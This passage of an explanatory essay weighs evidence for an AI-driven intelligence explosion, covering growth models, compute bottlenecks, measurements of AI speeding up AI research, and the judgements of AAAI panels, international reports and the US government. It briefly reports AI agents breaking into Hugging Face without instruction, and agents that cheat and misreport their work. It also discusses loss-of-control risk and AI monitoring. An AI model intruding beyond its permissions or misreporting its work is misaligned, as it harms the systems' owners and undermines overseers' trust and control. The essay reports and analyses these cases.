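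Economists have tried to estimate which effect is stronger. Luis Garicano and Alex Imas concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, as Smith relates in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), Tom Cunningham and colleagues used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. They roughly calculated that acceleration would sustain itself only if each extra point on the index raised research productivity by about 15 per cent. Even if AI had already made research four times as productive, which they think is very likely an overestimate, the gain would be only about 9 per cent per point. They caution that there is almost no direct evidence on how much each point raises productivity.

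Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, uses the same model to argue that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. The generous figure of 9 per cent falls short by less than a factor of two, so Naam's larger gap depends on AI now helping researchers much less than that figure implies. He adds that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he may be doing the same.

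The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks the loop could strengthen abruptly. Smith quotes his argument that AI research resembles mathematics, where AI went from failing at simple addition to solving famous open problems in about three years. In both fields a machine can check its results, practise thousands of times and benefit from persistence. Patel estimates that an automated researcher would do about fifty times as much work each week as a person, because it would work faster and around the clock. How much that would help again depends on λ. Naam has argued that large groups of AI agents are less effective than many people believe, and fifty times the work might include a lot of duplication.

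### Computing power and experiments

Researchers need computers to test their ideas, and having more or cleverer researchers does not by itself provide them. Naam argues that keeping up the present pace of progress already takes exponentially more computing power and money. If ideas become plentiful while experiments stay expensive, the shortage of experiments may limit progress.

Economists describe such limits with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution. The elasticity, σ (sigma), measures how easily one input can replace another. With equal weights on computing power C and research labour L, research output is

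F = (½C^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

At an elasticity of 0.5, this reduces to 2CL/(C + L). If C stays at 1 while L rises from 1 to 100, output rises only from 1 to 1.98, and no amount of labour can raise it above 2. At an elasticity of 1, the formula becomes the square root of C times L. Output then has no upper limit as L grows, and the same is true at any higher elasticity.

| Research labour (start = 1) | Output if σ = 0.5 | Output if σ = 1 | Output if σ = 2 |
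|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| Unlimited | 2 | Unlimited | Unlimited |

This would be a strong argument against an explosion driven by software alone if the elasticity were known to be around 0.5. An elasticity slightly below 1 also implies a ceiling, but a much higher one. With equal weights, unlimited labour could multiply output 16-fold at an elasticity of 0.8 and 512-fold at 0.9. Most people would call a several-hundredfold speed-up in research an explosion, even if it then stalled.

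The economists Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between computing power and researchers from the behaviour of four AI companies: OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Between 2014 and 2024, computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If the companies responded by buying far more computing power per employee, the two inputs must be fairly easy to substitute for each other. That method gave an elasticity of 2.58, at which a shortage of computing power would not prevent an intelligence explosion.

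Whitfill and Wu then changed one assumption. Realistic experiments may have to grow along with the best models, so progress may depend on the number of experiments near the size of those models rather than on the raw amount of computing. On that assumption they estimated an elasticity of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments, and an explosion would then require ideas to get easier to find as the field advances. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, because human researchers could then set off an explosion without help from AI.

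Neither estimate deserves much confidence, partly because both rest on only 27 observations, one for each company in each year. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for the computing power that companies used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of what was used for training, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption weakens the pessimistic estimate more, because it holds the number of large experiments constant, and they warn that the result could be badly wrong. The optimistic estimate is also doubtful, because if raw computing power were the right measure, accounting for model size should have made no difference, but it made a very large one.

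One reply to the bottleneck argument is that better researchers need fewer or smaller experiments. A laboratory that can learn what it needs from a test at a thousandth of full size can run a thousand tests with the computing power that one full-size test would take. Whitfill and Wu assume that AI would be no better than people at drawing conclusions from small tests. If it were better, laboratories would learn more from the same chips, and the bottleneck would limit progress less.

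A second reply is that computing power would also rise if AI improved chip design and chip production, two feedback loops that Forethought describes. These loops are slower, so the bottleneck argument is stronger against an explosion within months than against one that takes many years.

During its study of Anthropic, METR looked for limits in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress over the next twelve months. It saw no evidence of major ones, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). But METR's researchers changed their minds about possible bottlenecks several times and had no confidence in the conclusion. Anthropic redacted the analysis, so outsiders cannot judge it.

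### Intelligence and its environment

François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, attacked an earlier step in Good's argument. In his 2017 essay *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*, he denied that intelligence is a property of a brain that an engineer can increase at will. He argued that a mind works through a particular body, in a particular environment, on problems that its upbringing and culture have prepared it for. He doubted that a human brain in an octopus's body would survive for more than a few days. He also argued that most human ability lies outside the individual, in language, books, tools and institutions. In his view, civilisation as a whole builds better thinkers, and no single mind could replace it by redesigning itself.

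Chollet is right that intelligence achieves little without tools and information. But a chimpanzee that grows up in a human home does not learn algebra, so differences between brains can matter enormously even in the same environment. Today's AI systems already learn from much of what civilisation has written down and can use many of its tools. And the cycle of AI improving AI could take place in a laboratory with thousands of AI agents, which is closer to the collective process he described than to a lone genius.

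His argument is strongest when a machine can learn only from the outside world. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* makes a modern version of it. In mathematics and programming, AI can generate problems, check the answers and train on those that pass. The game-playing program AlphaZero mastered chess in four hours by training in a simulated environment. Other subjects don't offer such easy feedback, and AI systems still need much more data than people do to learn something new. Those who expect rapid progress reply that automated researchers would find more efficient ways to learn and then need little real-world experience in each new field.

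AI research is unusually well suited to this kind of learning because its environment consists mostly of computers. A program can change some training code, run it and measure the result, all within a data centre. Chollet's objection is therefore weak against the claim that AI will speed up AI research. It is stronger against the further claim that the resulting systems would be superhuman at medicine, diplomacy or running a factory, where the speed of learning would depend on how quickly patients, governments and machinery respond.

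### Slow spread through the economy

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor focus on what happens after AI methods are invented, when companies must develop products and people must adopt them. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they had redesigned their buildings and working practices, which took about forty years. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect hospitals, courts and banks to move cautiously where mistakes could do serious harm, however fast the technology improves.

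Smith questions the comparison because studies of electrification and computer-controlled machines suggest to him that a technology spreads quickly in a given use once it is good enough to be worth adopting. Slow progress across a whole economy may therefore consist of many sudden local changes, and AI that improved rapidly could become good enough for many uses at nearly the same time.

A more basic reply is that the loop does not have to wait for the rest of the economy, because AI companies can use their models in their own research before anyone else has access. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic's acceleration in 2026 came from models it had not released. Narayanan and Kapoor give good reasons to doubt that an explosion in AI capability would immediately transform daily life, but not to doubt the explosion itself. Slow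 adoption would also offer little protection if an AI escaped human control, since the AI would not need customers.

Their argument does apply to the loop in one respect. If developers can discover a system's weaknesses only by using it in real organisations, slow adoption will also slow improvement. But real-world experience is less necessary for learning to write training code than for learning to drive safely, which is hard without years on real roads.

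### Has AI begun to accelerate AI research?

By late 2025 some sceptics thought the evidence had already refuted the prediction of an intelligence explosion. El Louadi (2025) wrote in *Humanity in the Age of AI* that nobody had observed sustained self-improvement in the sixty years since Good's paper, and that AI progress showed no sign of acceleration. His main chart cannot support the second claim. He calculated what he calls the observed trend by applying an established scaling law to the growth in training compute (the amount of calculation used to train a model). A line drawn this way would look smooth whether or not AI had begun to speed up research.

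El Louadi also compared research spending with scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Spending rose from $52 billion in 2020 to a projected $250 billion in 2025, while the annual gain in scores fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6. But scores cannot exceed 100 per cent, so gains must shrink as models approach that limit.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) fitted several kinds of curve to four measures of AI capability and checked how well each curve predicted data left out of the fit. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. People developed that technique, so faster progress is not in itself evidence that AI is improving AI.

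OpenAI's figures on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, show a sharper change. They track loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, in this case the company's own code. Loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and has now fallen below 0.8. On OpenAI's chart, the fall becomes much steeper in 2026.

AI as a whole may not have sped up as much as pretraining has. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz points out that pretraining hardly improved in the nearly three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, because most of OpenAI's progress came from later stages of training. He also reports, but doubts, Ord's suspicion that the shape of the curve may be an artefact of measurement. OpenAI credits most of the acceleration to long-term research and investment in computing power, and a smaller part to automation, though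 AI has helped design its newest models.

METR's study of Anthropic addresses the loop more directly. From August to October, its researchers examined internal data, including results from unreleased models, and interviewed staff. They found that Anthropic's scores on its own version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. According to Infobae, they were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. That counts against El Louadi's other claim, that progress depends entirely on the resources people provide, but it does not refute the bottleneck argument, since researchers also need computing power for experiments.

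Each point on this index represents roughly the same percentage gain in effective computing power, so a steady rise in points means exponential growth and an accelerating rise means faster-than-exponential growth. A positive *a* would produce an accelerating rise, but a company can also accelerate for a while by adding resources, even when *a* is negative. The growth model holds computing power fixed, while Anthropic's budget was growing quickly, so an accelerating rise isn't enough to show that *a* is positive. The study also covers only about a year, and METR noted that the index favours tasks that are easy to check and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow.

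The result surprised people who had followed the subject closely. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the company's redactions by saying that the details would show other developers how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

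In informal polls, Anthropic employees who used its strongest internal model gave a much higher estimate, saying on average that it made them about twelve times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, and its earlier work supports that caution. In early 2025, experienced programmers in a trial by METR (2026) took 19 per cent longer when they could use AI. A later trial pointed to a modest speed-up, but programmers who expected the largest gains often declined to take part, so the true figure may be higher.

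Even a real gain in one task has a smaller effect on the whole job. In July METR (2026) considered a researcher who used to spend half the working day writing code and now produces eight times as much. In a standard economic model, this multiplies the researcher's overall output by the square root of eight, or about 2.8. The actual gain would be smaller if AI writes longer code to do the same job, or code that is barely worth having. A company's progress also depends on computing power and coordination, as well as each researcher's output.

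Another approach is to measure AI's share of the research, although this does not measure how fast the research moves. Naam notes that in Anthropic's chart of Claude's role in the company's research, AI collaborated on or led more than 90 per cent of tasks but completed none entirely by itself.

He relies more on OpenAI's records. On research tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, the company's models succeeded without help 86 per cent of the time. They succeeded 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about 15 minutes, whereas benchmark results would suggest roughly four hours for one of OpenAI's leading models. By November, Naam was arguing in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap between real work and the forecasts had widened since June. This is good evidence that AI could not run a laboratory alone in 2026. It is weaker evidence about whether AI can speed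 up research, because an assistant that needs frequent correction can still save a researcher a lot of time.

A test of AI research quality also found clear shortcomings. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a contest in which volunteers had cut the time to train a small language model from 45 minutes to under two. METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 per run to improve on an already highly optimised version. The best two, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, made it about 1 and 1.5 per cent faster, though stronger models have appeared since. The contest's maintainer thought about 70 per cent of the AI-generated ideas were usable in principle, but many were not very original.

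Naam observed in September that even the most powerful models struggled to learn reliably from experience and failed in surprising ways on tasks people find easy. They still needed skilled people to set their direction and correct them when they went wrong. A model with these faults would be a poor replacement for those people, even if it made their work much faster.

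## What have scientific bodies concluded?

The clearest collective dismissal of the intelligence explosion argument came in 2009, from a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a leading scientific society for AI researchers. Later panels have taken the idea more seriously, and two members of the 2009 panel have since signed a paper urging governments to prepare for an intelligence explosion.

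### The 2009 panel

Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher who was then AAAI's president, set up the panel in 2008 and chaired it with Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell University. Its 25 members included the machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng, the roboticist Sebastian Thrun and the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden. AAAI asked them to consider what AI might achieve and when, and its brief mentioned Good's intelligence explosion and Vinge's singularity.

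The members talked by email and phone for several months and divided into three subgroups. David McAllester led the subgroup on the pace of AI, public concerns and control, Milind Tambe led the one on disruptive advances, and David Waltz led the one on ethics and law. Nineteen of the members met for two days in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where molecular biologists had met in 1975 to discuss the safety of recombinant DNA, then a new technique for altering genetic material.

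In their interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (August 2009), Horvitz and Selman welcomed the parallel with biologists' 1975 Asilomar meeting on recombinant DNA but thought the two situations were very different. They wrote that the biologists had faced an urgent problem, while AI had made "relatively graceful, ongoing progress" at a pace its researchers openly found somewhat disappointing.

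The panel expressed "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a "coming singularity" and any large-scale loss of control over intelligent systems. McAllester's subgroup suggested that scientists tell the public how unlikely these radical outcomes were, explain why they felt comfortable, and direct attention to more immediate practical problems.

This judgement was that an explosion was improbable, not impossible, but Horvitz and Selman did not say how improbable, or over what period. They also gave almost none of the reasoning that scientists were supposed to share with the public. The closest they came to an argument was their remark about disappointing progress. That is a better reason to doubt an early explosion than to doubt one altogether, because Good's argument does not depend on how soon people build the first ultraintelligent machine.

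The question of timing seems to have been dropped. AAAI had asked Tambe's subgroup to study the "nature and timing" of disruptive advances, but in the interim report the second subgroup's subject is "shorter-term challenges". Horvitz and Selman wrote before the panel had issued a final report, and AAAI's page on the study still offers only the chairs' report and some slides from a conference briefing. Neither the page nor the interim report gives the number of members who dissented.

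Some members also wanted research to define "intelligence explosion" better and distinguish its possible forms, which they expected to clarify how likely each was. This request is hard to reconcile with the advice to reassure the public, because it is difficult to be confident that something is improbable before defining it. A sceptic could reply that every version proposed at the time looked improbable, but Horvitz and Selman did not examine each one. The panel also saw value in research on how to understand and verify the behaviour of complex computer systems.

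The panel showed some foresight about nearer dangers. Its members imagined malicious software that would learn about people and organisations, reason about them and then secretly take damaging actions, but they assumed that criminals or hostile governments would be behind it. In 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without being told to. That incident combined the kind of attack the panel had foreseen with a failure of control, which it had considered unlikely on a large scale.

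Even in 2009, the press did not convey the reassurance well. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists the coverage, which began in July with a New York Times article headed "Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man".

### A change of mood

In *Intelligence Explosion*, a set of slides from about five years later, Selman recalled that the 2009 panel had seen a need for careful study but no great urgency. The warnings had come from outside AI research, and the panel's members had found them alarmist. Selman said that "a good fraction" of AI researchers now felt differently, because progress appeared to be accelerating dramatically.

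His main reason was that machines were at last beginning to see and hear. For half a century, researchers had developed methods of reasoning and planning that assumed something else would describe the machine's surroundings to it. Selman said that Thrun's self-driving car Stanley had driven "blind" in 2005. Once perception worked, engineers could connect it to those methods.

Perception worked because of deep learning, which trains large networks of simple artificial neurons on examples. The core ideas dated from the mid-1980s, but they needed far more data and computing power than anyone then had. Selman noted that researchers had not predicted this advance and that many had moved away from neural networks. This weakens the authority of the 2009 judgement, since the field's leading experts had not foreseen its most important development a few years ahead. It does not show that they were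 wrong about an intelligence explosion, because Selman gave evidence that AI had improved but none that it had begun to improve itself.

Selman still saw large gaps, and illustrated one with a sentence about a large ball that crashed through a table "because it was made of Styrofoam". People know at once that "it" refers to the table, but he wasn't sure that machines would acquire the common sense to work that out. Language models now routinely answer such questions.

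Selman wrote that more researchers thought human-level AI was approaching, but that they did not agree on what to do about it. The biologists of 1975 could contain their experiments physically and ban the most dangerous ones. AI researchers might agree to ban autonomous lethal drones, but face recognition already existed, and self-driving cars needed much of the same technology. He thought it more promising to build safeguards into AI systems, such as provable limits on their behaviour or a second AI that monitors the first.

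In 2016, Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence published its first report, which looked ahead to life in a North American city in 2030. Horvitz had started the project, and Peter Stone, who had served with him on the 2009 panel, chaired the study panel. The panel saw no cause for concern that AI was an imminent threat to humankind, and thought that machines with long-term goals and intentions of their own were unlikely in the near future. Both conclusions are about the near term, so someone who expected an intelligence explosion in 2050 could have accepted them.

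### The AAAI survey of 2025

AAAI (2025), published in March, is a broader report on the future of AI research, with AGI as one of its 17 topics. Its panel again had 25 members, seven of whom had also served in 2009, including both chairs of the earlier panel. The panel also surveyed AAAI's community and received 475 responses, about a fifth of them from students. Two-thirds of the respondents worked mainly in universities and 19 per cent in corporate research, and just over half were in North America.

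In the survey's best-known result, 76 per cent of respondents said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI. TechSpot took this to mean that researchers doubted the value of adding more computing power and data to current models. The question covered current approaches in general, not only language models, so the answer is more pessimistic than many summaries suggest.

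But the answer concerns only whether scaling current approaches will succeed. A respondent could think that very unlikely and still expect someone to invent a better method within a few years. Nor does the result count directly against an intelligence explosion, because automated researchers might find the new method. The word "scaling" is also vague. Developers have since improved models greatly by training them to reason in steps, and respondents could reasonably disagree about whether that extends a current approach or replaces it.

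The size of the sample behind the figure is also uncertain. News reports describe 76 per cent of 475 researchers, but respondents chose which topics to answer questions on. Slightly over 55 per cent answered the questions on reasoning, and only 31 per cent answered those on robots and other AI with physical bodies. If half answered the questions on AGI, the 76 per cent would be about 180 people.

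Other answers in the survey suggest why they were doubtful. Among those who answered the questions on reasoning, 62 per cent thought that symbolic methods, which manipulate explicit rules and logic, would have to make up at least half of the techniques in a system that reasoned as well as a person. On that view, enlarging a network that learns patterns from text would never be enough. Language models have since succeeded in mathematics, which has made that view harder to defend.

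Respondents also preferred designing AI with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits to pursuing AGI directly, by 77 per cent to 23. Van der Weij, writing on the forum LessWrong, interpreted this as a lack of agreement that AGI should be the field's main goal. The result concerns researchers' preferences and provides little evidence of what they expect to happen.

The chapter on ethics and safety, which Conitzer and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell led, offers an explanation for the field's earlier attitude. AI had gone through several "winters", periods of disillusionment that followed exaggerated promises, so researchers learned to avoid speculating about the future and left it to philosophers such as Bostrom. If that is right, the scepticism of 2009 partly reflected professional caution and was weaker evidence about AI than it seemed. The caution had some basis, though,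 since earlier enthusiasts had promised too much.

Conitzer and Russell added that some ideas were no longer futuristic. Five years earlier, they wrote, most AI researchers would have laughed at the idea that developers could guide a leading system by telling it in plain English to answer as a wise and peaceful person would. Alan Mackworth, who had also served on the 2009 panel, led the chapter on AI with physical bodies. It found no intrinsic obstacle so far to building machines that match or exceed human performance in the physical world, although nobody could yet do so.

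### The International AI Safety Reports

In 2023 governments at the Bletchley Park summit in England commissioned a regular scientific assessment of advanced AI. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, chairs it. The first *International AI Safety Report*, from January 2025, recorded broad agreement that existing systems could not permanently escape human control. Experts disagreed widely about whether AI would do so in the next several years, with opinions ranging from those who thought it implausible to those who thought it likely.

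The second edition, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), came out in February with contributions from more than 100 experts. Over 30 countries and international organisations nominated its advisory panel. The contributors included prominent doubters, with Kapoor as a writer and Narayanan as a senior adviser. The report does not necessarily represent the views of any contributor or government, so it is best read as a summary of research.

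Bengio and colleagues called the evidence on automated AI research mixed. In one set of tests, AI agents outperformed human researchers on two-hour tasks but did worse on eight-hour tasks. These tests leave out much of what slows real research, such as unclear goals and the long wait to learn whether a new idea has improved a model. Bengio and colleagues also wrote that if each advance that speeds up research makes the next one easier, "decades of progress could happen in years". They identified this feedback as a major gap in the evidence, and did not know how much human oversight the process would need or whether slow, large experiments would hold it back.

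They also set out four scenarios for 2030 from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), each with a precedent:

| Scenario | AI in 2030 | Precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Does tasks of several hours, unreliably and with much help | Passenger aircraft, which stopped getting faster around 1960 |
| Progress slows | A useful assistant | Antibiotics, after the easy discoveries ran out |
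| Progress continues | An expert collaborator on projects of up to a month | Moore's law |
| Progress accelerates | Matches or surpasses people at cognitive tasks | DNA sequencing, which improved faster than exponentially |

The OECD considered all four scenarios plausible and gave no probabilities. The fourth, driven partly by AI's contribution to its own development, is the closest to Good's prediction but still well short of it. In that scenario, AI would be about as capable as a human remote worker and would usually lag behind people at physical tasks. The first scenario assumed that gains would run into fundamental limits after 2025, and the rapid progress of 2026 has already made it look much less likely.

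The second edition's findings on control resembled the first's. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, AI had become better at operating autonomously, and the risk of losing control of it remained. These findings are far less reassuring than those of 2009, but they are not a forecast that people will lose control.

### The United Nations panel

The UN General Assembly appointed the 40 members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), which published a preliminary report in July. The panel's co-chair Maria Ressa said that it had required broad scientific consensus before including a finding, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). This makes the report's statements on self-improvement more notable, because a minority of members could not have added them alone.

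The panel wrote that the field was advancing towards networks of AI agents and "ultimately, self-improving systems". It said developers reportedly used AI to generate 75 per cent of their new code, creating a feedback loop that would make a loss of control more likely. Some forecasters expected the loop to accelerate progress, but the panel did not make that prediction itself. The Straits Times' *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* adds that the panel thought shortages of energy and good data might limit growth in the near term.

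In September the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI examined the break-in at Hugging Face. Its *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) concluded that three conditions for a loss of control had occurred together outside the laboratory: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. The panel defined "loss of control" as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI. It did not predict a severe case, but it refused to treat uncertainty about one as evidence that AI would remain controllable, whereas the 2009 panel had reassured the public on much thinner evidence.

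### Horvitz's second verdict

Horvitz gave a very different judgement in September 2026, in a paper he wrote with 21 others. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) defines an explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. Horvitz and his co-authors believe, based on preliminary evidence, that better software alone could produce one, and they want governments to prepare urgently.

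The paper presents its authors' views, not those of AAAI or any other body. Sheila McIlraith is the only other member of the 2009 panel who signed it, so it cannot show that the remaining 23 have changed their minds. It is also not fully independent of the recent international assessments. Bengio chairs the safety reports, co-chairs the UN panel and signed the paper, and at least five of his co-authors worked on the 2026 safety report. Agreement among these documents is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among unconnected groups would be.

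Several authors work for companies with an interest in the subject. Jakub Pachocki is at OpenAI, Jack Clark at Anthropic and Horvitz at Microsoft. But the paper suggests that governments consider requiring such companies to report on their automated research, admit outside auditors and perhaps limit how much capabilities may rise in a given period. Companies seeking only publicity would be unlikely to propose this, although large firms can sometimes bear regulation more easily than their rivals.

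| | Horvitz and Selman, 2009 | Chan and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence explosion | "Overall skepticism" | Possible, and perhaps soon |
| Loss of control | Sceptical that it would happen on a large scale | A severe risk, which at the extreme includes human extinction |
| Pace of AI | Graceful but somewhat disappointing | Rapid, with AI writing most of the code at the companies that build it |
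| Definition of an explosion | Some members want a better one | A working definition, but no precise test |
| Advice | Reassure the public and concentrate on nearer problems | Monitor automated research, find ways to constrain it and prepare for the effects |

The two positions in the first row are largely compatible, because an unlikely event can still be possible. The advice has changed much more. In 2009 low probability seemed a good reason to work on other problems, whereas Chan and colleagues argue that even an uncertain prospect deserves urgent attention when the stakes are so high. Someone could agree with both groups about the odds at the time and still think the earlier advice was a mistake.

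The pace of AI progress explains much of the remaining difference. Horvitz and Selman had no examples of AI doing a significant share of AI research. Chan and colleagues could cite Anthropic's estimate that the share of its research and development that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1 to 26 per cent between March and August 2026. They tentatively extrapolate that AI will be able to do research projects lasting months by mid-2028. They also acknowledge that AI agents still cheat, misreport their work and fail at some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete.

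Chan and colleagues begin by estimating the size of an automated workforce. OpenAI's computers can generate about 10 trillion tokens (the fragments of text that language models produce) each day. In one set of tests, models used about 500,000 tokens on a task that would take a person up to a working day. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, compared with the thousands that a leading company employs. They allow for a tenfold error in either direction. The calculation also assumes that an AI as good as an expert would cost no more to run than today's models, and it leaves out the computing power that these researchers would need for experiments.

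Chan and colleagues then ask whether so much labour could outweigh diminishing returns. In the growth model of the previous section, progress accelerates if λ, the return to adding researchers, exceeds β, the rate at which ideas get harder to find. They use the ratio of λ to β, called r, which must be greater than 1 for progress to accelerate. They take their figures from a 2025 study by Anson Ho of Epoch AI and Whitfill, whose central estimates of r for three areas of AI research lie between 1.2 and 1.9. If r stayed in that range and nothing else slowed research, full automation would make progress ten times faster within about a year and a half.

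The uncertainty is large enough to reverse the conclusion, because in two of the three areas the range that Ho and Whitfill consider 90 per cent likely extends below 1, where progress would slow down. The averages also put λ at 1.40 and β at 1.01, which oddly implies that doubling the number of researchers would raise their output 2.6-fold. Ord's model caps λ at 1 because of duplicated work, which Chan and colleagues themselves list among the obstacles. With λ at 1 and β unchanged, progress would not accelerate. If the data fix only the ratio of λ to β, β would have to fall to about 0.72, and the tenfold speed-up would take around 23 months instead of 17.

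Chan and colleagues point out another likely bias. The historical estimates come from years when computing power grew quickly, so some of the gains attributed to researchers may have come from more chips. Other omissions, such as ignoring improvements made to models after their initial training, could make r too low.

The evidence on the remaining obstacles is even more limited. Chan and colleagues describe the evidence on computing power as mixed, and they have only indirect evidence that tasks that are hard to automate would not hold back the loop. They have no direct evidence on how much slow processes, such as training runs that can take three months or more, would limit it. They consider current productivity gains too small to set off an explosion but probably approaching the threshold. This evidence supports calling an explosion possible but is not strong enough to call it likely.

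The definition of an intelligence explosion that some members of the 2009 panel asked for is still incomplete. Chan and colleagues want companies to report data that would help governments detect the start of one, but they concede that making the idea measurable is "tricky" and leave that to future work. Until that is done, a government could have all the data it asked for and still not know whether an explosion had begun.

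## How have governments described the prospect?

The US government took a position on the intelligence explosion in October 2016, seven years after the AAAI panel, in the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. The council coordinates science policy across the executive branch, and its Committee on Technology had endorsed the text. The document created no legal duties, but it was an official view rather than outside advice.

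### Early dismissals, 2016 to 2018

The committee agreed with what it called the consensus of private-sector experts, that general AI (its term for AGI) would not arrive "for at least decades". In a covering letter, President Barack Obama's science adviser, John Holdren, and his chief technology officer, Megan Smith, called it very unlikely that machines would match people's broad intelligence within 20 years (before 2036). In a footnote, the committee said it was far from certain that an intelligence explosion was "likely, or even possible", and suggested that machine intelligence might keep rising gradually even after it passed the human level. The committee did not deny that machines could one day surpass people.

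Its main evidence on timing was the record of failed predictions. In 1957 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon said that computers would outplay people at chess within ten years, but it took forty. The council also cited a survey in which half of the AI researchers who responded thought human-level AI at least 50 per cent likely by 2040. The passage is reprinted in *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of AGI. The survey result is hard to reconcile with Holdren and Smith's letter. Someone who gave AGI even odds by 2040 and thought it very unlikely before 2036 would have to place almost all of that chance in the four years between. The council fairly called the survey's predictions highly uncertain, but its own forecast was no more certain.

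The council concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligence should have "little impact on current policy". It argued that the government should do almost exactly the same things in the near to medium term whether or not the fears were justified: deal with the security, privacy and safety problems that AI already caused, and fund research on longer-term ones.

This argument is better than the forecast because it could hold even if the date were badly wrong. It depends on how much the two sets of policies overlap. They overlapped a great deal in 2016, because no company had a system powerful enough to be worth restraining, but they overlap less now. In 2026, for example, Chan and colleagues asked governments to consider limits on how fast AI capabilities may rise. Such limits would make little sense to an official who thought an intelligence explosion impossible.

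The council also wanted the government to watch for signs that AGI was approaching, and asked researchers what to look for. Some suggested a robot that could do all the housework a person can. Others suggested a single method that could handle problems that had each needed a separate one, or a program that could apply what it had learned in one field to another. Language models have since gone a long way towards the last two in about seven years.

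Before writing the document, the White House invited public comments and received 161. Stephen Smith, writing for AAAI, reported that most AI researchers were sceptical of superintelligence as Bostrom had described it. Sven Koenig, writing for the AI group of the Association for Computing Machinery, said most experts thought a "technological singularity" was decades away and might never happen. Ryan Hagemann of the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, advised officials to avoid alarming language because nobody could quantify the risk.

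Tim Day of the US Chamber of Commerce went further and argued that fears of rogue AI are based on the assumption that machines can become conscious. But the fears don't require that assumption, because OpenAI's agents did not need to be conscious to break into Hugging Face.

Officials also heard the opposite case. Bostrom's institute at Oxford proposed research on topics including how to stop an AI from resisting when people interrupt it. Manuel Beltran of Boeing warned that AGI had "dubious benefits and ominous consequences". Smith, though sceptical about superintelligence, wanted a new discipline of AI safety engineering and asked the government to consider limiting the speed and scale at which machines make decisions in some settings.

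Obama told *Wired* that autumn that most people were worrying about their jobs, not the singularity, according to Robohub's *White House releases reports focusing on opportunities and challenges of AI*. He spoke of general AI as three to five decades away, "if ever", and trusted that later generations would see it coming and work out what to do. Apart from the timeline, his remark assumes that people will see AGI coming early enough to respond.

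HuffPost's *The Future And Artificial Intelligence* accepted the council's logic but objected that the council assumed the long-term concerns really were long-term. The objection is a good one, because the council noted in its own footnote that expert opinion ranged from 2030 to centuries away, and 2030 was then only 14 years off. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard (2016), in *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI*, mocked the council's remark that many people compared AI's promise to that of mobile computing. He thought the first appearance of life on Earth and the evolution of the human brain were better comparisons, and he suspected that the officials knew this but did not want to frighten the public.

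A second official report, JASON's *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence*, appeared in January 2017. JASON is an independent group of scientists who advise the US Defense Department, which is free to ignore their advice. The group wrote that most computer scientists considered claims of existential threats from AI "at best uninformed". It thought AI extremely important to the military, as the Federation of American Scientists (2017) noted, but distinguished it sharply from AGI, which it regarded as a small research area whose fame was "disproportionate to its size", a phrase quoted in ITPro's *US scientists rule out AI as a threat to humanity*. JASON advised the department to spend only modestly on AGI and more on AI that assists people.

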